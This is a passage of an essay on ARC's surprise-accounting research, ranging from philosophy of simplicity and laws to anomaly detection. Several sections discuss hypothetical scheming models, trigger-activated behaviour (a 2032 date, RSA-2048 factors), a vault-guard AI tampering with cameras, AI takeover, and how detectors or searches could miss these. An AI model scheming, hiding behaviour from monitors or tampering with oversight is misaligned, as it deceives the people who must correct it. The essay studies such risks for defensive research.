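Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, which means preferring predicates that people have used successfully in past predictions. This preference is easy to turn into a code based on past use. Suppose people have used "green" 1,000 times and never used "grue". If we add one to each count so that neither word has a probability of zero, "green" takes almost no bits and "grue" takes about 10. The rule is sensible for terms with a long record, such as "edge detector" in the study of vision, but most of the features that sparse autoencoders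 find are new and have no record.

David Lewis described a more extreme form of the problem in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that the laws of nature are the regularities in the systematic description of the world that best balances simplicity and strength. But for any description, however complicated, one can define a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the description is true and to nothing in other worlds, then replace the description with "everything is F". The new version is as strong as the original and could hardly be simpler. The single word for "mirrored by De Morgan's laws" shortened the description of ARC's circuit in the same way, as U_bad's one-bit name did for a million random bits.

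Lewis concluded that simplicity means nothing until we restrict the basic vocabulary. He required the basic predicates to refer to perfectly natural properties, the ones that make things genuinely similar, and he expected physicists to discover them. Mass and charge are the usual examples. Other properties can be defined from the perfectly natural ones, and those that need longer definitions are less natural.

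This would solve the problem if we knew which properties were natural, but Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that we might not. Scientists choose theories for their simplicity and strength in the vocabulary they have. If that vocabulary did not match the natural properties, their evidence would not show it, and they could follow good scientific practice forever without finding the laws.

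The natural properties of physics are at the wrong level for explaining neural networks. They describe the charges in a chip, but the same network can run on two chips with very different circuits. We would need properties that are natural for computations, and some facts about a network suggest which to use. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so we can't freely rotate the units of a ReLU layer without changing what the network does. This gives the individual units a special status. Where the activations can be rotated without changing what the network does, no direction is special, and a language that favors one adds bits for an arbitrary choice.

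Such symmetries can rule out some languages, but they don't determine which of the rest to use. A layer's units may have a special status and still be hard to understand, which is why researchers look for features that span many units. Sutter and colleagues' preference for linear maps likewise depends on treating a network's original coordinates as natural.

### Results relative to a language

In *A Better Best System Account of Lawhood* (2009), Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed giving up the search for natural properties. They argue that simplicity, strength and the balance between them are only defined relative to a choice of basic kinds, so two systems that use different kinds can't be compared for simplicity. On their account, a law is always relative to some set of kinds. Physics has its laws relative to mass and charge, and ecology can have its own relative to species and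 populations, without either set of laws being more correct.

This view still allows Lewis's predicate F, because "everything is F" is a law relative to a vocabulary whose only basic kind is F. Cohen and Callender can accept this, since nobody has any use for that vocabulary. Their answer is adequate for scientists who already share an interest in certain kinds, but it helps less with an automated search, which has no interests and will use F if the rules allow it.

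The natural counterpart for surprise accounting is to score every explanation in several stated languages and report all the results. ARC's circuit has six sets of scores, and the full explanation has the lowest total in all of them. That is a much stronger finding than its total of 23 bits in one set. The NOT explanation scores better than the OR explanation in only two of the five languages in which both have scores, so any claim that one of these is better should name the language.

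Counting the languages in which each explanation wins is a poor way to choose between explanations, because the count depends on which languages we include. If we added three more variants of the language that uses one bit per layer, the NOT explanation would win in five out of eight languages, although we would have learned nothing about the circuit. Requiring an explanation to win in every language avoids this problem, but then anyone could disqualify the winner by adding a language with a special word for a rival explanation.

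The best protection is to fix the list of languages before anyone examines the network. The no-hypercompression inequality then applies to each language, so if we try m of them, the chance that at least one wrongly gives a rival a gain of K bits or more is at most m × 2^(−K). Searching 64 languages therefore weakens a margin by 6 bits, which is also the number of bits needed to name one of 64 reference classes.

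The list should include the distribution used to initialize the network's weights, because nobody chose it to favor a particular explanation. The rest of the list should depend on its purpose. Someone writing for human readers could include a code that has agreed well with people's rankings, while ARC would have no reason to.

An automated search needs a single number to minimize, so it would also need a rule for combining the scores. One rule uses each explanation's highest total in any language. Across the five languages with scores for all three explanations of ARC's circuit, that is 81.5 bits for the full explanation, 107.26 for the OR explanation and 165.7 for the NOT explanation. Another rule uses the largest gap between an explanation's total and the lowest total in the same language. The full explanation's gap is always zero, so it ranks first again, but the NOT explanation is now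 second, at 90.17 bits, and the OR explanation is last, at 101.25.

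## What follows when two explanations nearly tie

A near tie, like the one between the NOT and OR explanations of ARC's circuit, matters when people use the winning explanation to predict what a network will do on untried inputs, or to decide whether it did something for the usual reason. Two explanations with almost the same total surprise can lead to different conclusions in both cases.

### One exception in 256

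The following example is original, not ARC's. It changes the circuit to output FALSE on exactly one of its 256 possible inputs. A tree of seven AND gates takes the eight input bits, with NOTs placed so that the tree outputs TRUE only on that input. One more gate makes the whole circuit output FALSE whenever the tree outputs TRUE.

The 23-bit explanation still shows why the original part always outputs TRUE, so we only need to add to it. One option is to treat the tree as absent and record an unexplained exception. There could have been 0 to 256 exceptions, so specifying the number takes 8 bits. Specifying the position takes another 8, so this option adds 16 bits.

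The other option is to describe the tree, which takes 15 bits: 7 for the gates and 8 for the NOT choices at the inputs. Allowing NOTs on the wires between the gates adds no bits, because by De Morgan's laws, for each placement of those NOTs, exactly one choice of gates and input NOTs gives the right function. We also need a few bits to say how the tree attaches to the rest of the circuit, and these can decide which explanation has the lower total.

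| Language | Bits to record the exception | Bits to describe the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment takes no bits | 16 | 15 |
| Attachment takes 2 bits (the last gate is an AND, and the original circuit's wire into it has no NOT) | 16 | 17 |
| The same, but the tree could have attached after any of the 15 original gates | 16 | 20.9 |
| Attachment takes no bits, and an NML code describes the exceptions | 13.8 | 15 |
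| Attachment takes 2 bits, and a 4-bit word means "TRUE on exactly one input" | 16 | 14 |

The best explanation includes the tree in only two of the five languages. In the other three, a reader of the best explanation learns that the circuit has an exception but not what causes it.

Before we count the attachment, the two options stay about 1 bit apart as the circuit grows, because with n inputs the exception takes about 2n bits and the tree takes 2n − 1. A less selective tree widens the gap. If the tree ignores one of the eight inputs, it causes two exceptions, which take 23 bits to record in the first language, while the tree takes only 13. Describing the tree then gives the lower total in every language in the table.

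This comparison assumes that someone ran the circuit on all 256 inputs. If they ran only 255 and missed the only one where the tree matters, leaving out the tree adds no residual surprise, while describing it still takes about 15 bits. The explanation without the tree then has lower total surprise in every language where describing the tree takes any bits at all, so this failure comes from the missing data rather than the language.

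A stricter default would help a little. If we treat an undescribed part as random rather than absent, the tree has an even chance of spoiling each output, and the explanation has to say why it rarely does. Stating that the tree is a chain of ANDs takes 7 bits and lowers the chance of an exception to 1 in 256 per input. Specifying the NOT choices would take 8 more bits and save only 1.4 bits over the 255 inputs, so the best explanation still doesn't identify the exception, though it does give a reason to suspect that there is one.

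### Where the search spends its effort

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks the same problem could defeat an automated search for explanations. He set out his doubts in three posts, which ARC recommends for understanding the objections to its plans. The search would have a budget set as a percentage of the computation used to train the model, and would start with whatever was easiest and most important to explain according to its loss. He worries about scheming, where a model behaves well for now in order to gain power later. Scheming isn't relevant to the model's performance, and describing it doesn't make the rest of the explanation simpler, so the search might run out of budget before finding it.

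Requiring the search to explain everything wouldn't solve this. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the network contains no deeper reason. A model might also have learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. If the score rewards connecting these facts, the search could waste computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned. But if the search may accept any regularity as a brute fact, it could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to".

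One commenter compared the search to training. Reducing the loss determines which facts a model memorizes and which it derives from general rules, without anyone having to specify them. A search run in parallel with training could divide the facts the same way. It wouldn't treat a deceptive model's good behavior as a brute fact, because the model itself derives that behavior from its goals. Matolcsi objected that training only has to produce a capable model, while the search has to cover scheming reliably and also avoid spending effort on everything else that is irrelevant to performance.

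An ARC researcher replied that the best reason for the work was the nearer-term goal of a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. The researcher hoped to postpone the problem of brute facts, but then agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application could avoid it, because any model worth worrying about learns from real-world data.

Christiano went further in 2026, writing that the plan no longer seems to need anything like a budget divided among questions, because ARC no longer wants a separate explanation for each behavior. The advice that ARC hopes to record during training would serve for all typical questions about the network, although a very specific question that takes n bits to pick out may need another n bits of advice. The estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer, so the explanation wouldn't have to include them.

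Under this plan, the treatment of the extra tree would depend on how it got into the circuit. If training built it, the explanation should include it as learned structure. If it got there by chance, it would count as detail, and finding the exception might take another 8 bits of advice from someone who already had a reason to ask about that input.

Christiano says capacity is still a question for facts about the data. He wants to model whatever facts are needed to predict the network's loss, with a preference for simpler ones. He doesn't expect these to include "the model always behaves well", because as a claim about the data it is about as complicated as the model itself. Switching between ordinary programming languages wouldn't offset such a large difference in complexity. However, surprise accounting takes the network as given. If statements about the data could refer to the network,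 the same claim would take only a few words, so Christiano's argument depends on using a language that doesn't allow this.

These answers are still mostly untested. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, someone replying on ARC's behalf says ARC can't yet produce the exhaustive explanations it wants even for the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Matolcsi thinks the ambitious plan has about zero chance of working.

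### Refitting an explanation to rare events

When a reader of the 2024 post asked how to use surprise accounting in practice, Hilton suggested a way to direct the search toward rare behavior. We might want to show that a model never does some bad thing, without yet knowing that this is true. Hilton proposed starting with a claim that sampling supports, such as that the model does it less than once in a million tries, then finding the best explanation for that claim and using it to work out how unlikely the bad thing is. For ARC's circuit, he thought the 23-bit explanation, which shows that all outputs are TRUE, was probably still the best one for the claim that at least 99 percent of them are.

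The altered circuit outputs TRUE on 99.6 percent of inputs, so the 99 percent claim holds for it too. If we treat undescribed parts as absent, the 23-bit explanation is again the best one for this claim, and it leads to the false conclusion that every output is TRUE.

Hilton's other suggestion resembles fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further for a narrower purpose. We would first find the best explanation for the model's overall loss, then adjust it using an objective that focuses on the tail of the distribution, where the bad event might happen. For the altered circuit, we would keep the 23-bit explanation and look for anything that could make the output FALSE. Tracing back from the last gate leads to the tree, whose ANDs give an estimate of 1 in 256, even if nobody has tried the exceptional input. But this requires an objective other than total surprise on the observed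 data, and Hilton said ARC was considering other objectives for events too rare to sample.

In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains that rare events matter because they can become much more common when the inputs change. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to fake convincing news from 2032, but they could randomize the details they can't guess, such as the president's name. An estimator that used the model's internals might find three neurons that each respond to one detail, and estimate what would happen if all three fired at once.

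Hilton and his colleagues tested simpler methods on transformers with one to four layers. The rare event, a chosen token becoming the model's top prediction, had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on the model's internals split the final activations for each sample into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as if the two parts were independent. It did better than plain sampling but worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the token. It used only the last hidden layer, so this result is weak evidence against methods that follow the computation through the whole network.

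Some triggers are so rare that even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to affect training. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* discusses an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor yet. Any distribution that testers can construct today gives those factors a negligible probability. Hilton suggests that testers might define a distribution implicitly, for example as all inputs that a certain hash function turns into a long string of zeros. A similar definition could cover the factors of RSA-2048, but someone would first have to suspect that they were the trigger.

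### What anomaly detection needs

ARC's 2022 plan requires an explanation specific enough to tell a real diamond from a doctored camera. It also requires a way to check whether a particular instance of the behavior happened for the reason the explanation gives.

Near ties make both requirements harder to meet. Suppose the model that predicts the vault's cameras uses two features, one for the diamond and one for a locked door, and that in every training case the diamond was there and the door was locked. One explanation of the predicted pictures relies on the diamond feature and another on the door feature. If they leave the same residual surprise, the shorter one ranks first. Only the diamond explanation flags the case where a thief leaves a fake diamond behind a locked door, while only the door explanation flags the case where a cleaner opens the door and the real diamond is still there.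 A one-bit difference in the length of a feature's name could therefore determine whether the detector catches the theft.

A detector could keep both explanations and flag any case that at least one of them fails to explain. It would then catch the thief but also raise an alarm about the cleaner. If it flagged only cases that neither explains, it would miss the thief. Changing one feature inside the model while holding the other fixed works better, because it produces new data on which the two explanations disagree.

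Matolcsi describes an even less useful explanation for a version of the example in which an AI guards the vault. The explanation is that the guard is competent and its goal is to make the cameras show a diamond. This is short in any language with a word for "goal", and it fits every training case. It also fits a guard that tampers with the cameras, so a detector that relied on it would miss the tampering. Banning goals from explanations isn't practical, since people explain many ordinary events, such as food appearing on a store's shelves, by what the staff are trying to do.

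Even a specific explanation may cause false alarms. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, which the guard defeats with a swarm of its own. The diamond stays in the vault for a very unusual reason, but nothing is wrong. Matolcsi suspects that even a new type of drill would cause false alarms, while others at ARC expect them only from stranger events. A broader definition of the usual reason would reduce false alarms but might also cover a scheming model's betrayal, since the model would be acting to gain power, as it always had.

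ARC has proposed looking for signs of tampering instead. If an honest guard carries out only half of its planned actions, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will still agree with each other. If a dishonest guard tampers with only half of the cameras, they will disagree. Matolcsi likes the idea but points out that if a robber tampered with the cameras, an honest guard that protected only half of them would look dishonest. He also thinks ARC may intend to delete parts of the explanation rather than parts of the plan. In that case the result could depend on the language, because different languages divide an explanation into different parts.

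ARC often studies an easier case where a slow, trusted model gives the right answers, and an anomaly is any input on which a faster model's answer differs. One could then settle near ties by running the slow model only on inputs that one explanation flags and the other doesn't. Finding the explanations could still be very hard. Matolcsi's example is a fast chess program whose moves usually match those of an exhaustive search, though its internal steps may have nothing in common with the search.

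The available experiments don't test ARC's idea directly. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think that such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and ways to evaluate them.

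In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher listed anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he couldn't begin to say how it would work, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic. Christiano still expects explanations to help define training objectives in terms of causes, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because he thinks the main difficulty will probably be finding explanations at all.

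ARC hopes that a good estimator could provide much of the protection without identifying causes. People could ask it how likely they would be to find something badly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. This wouldn't work if the takeover were hidden so well that an investigation would find nothing. ARC would then need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe.
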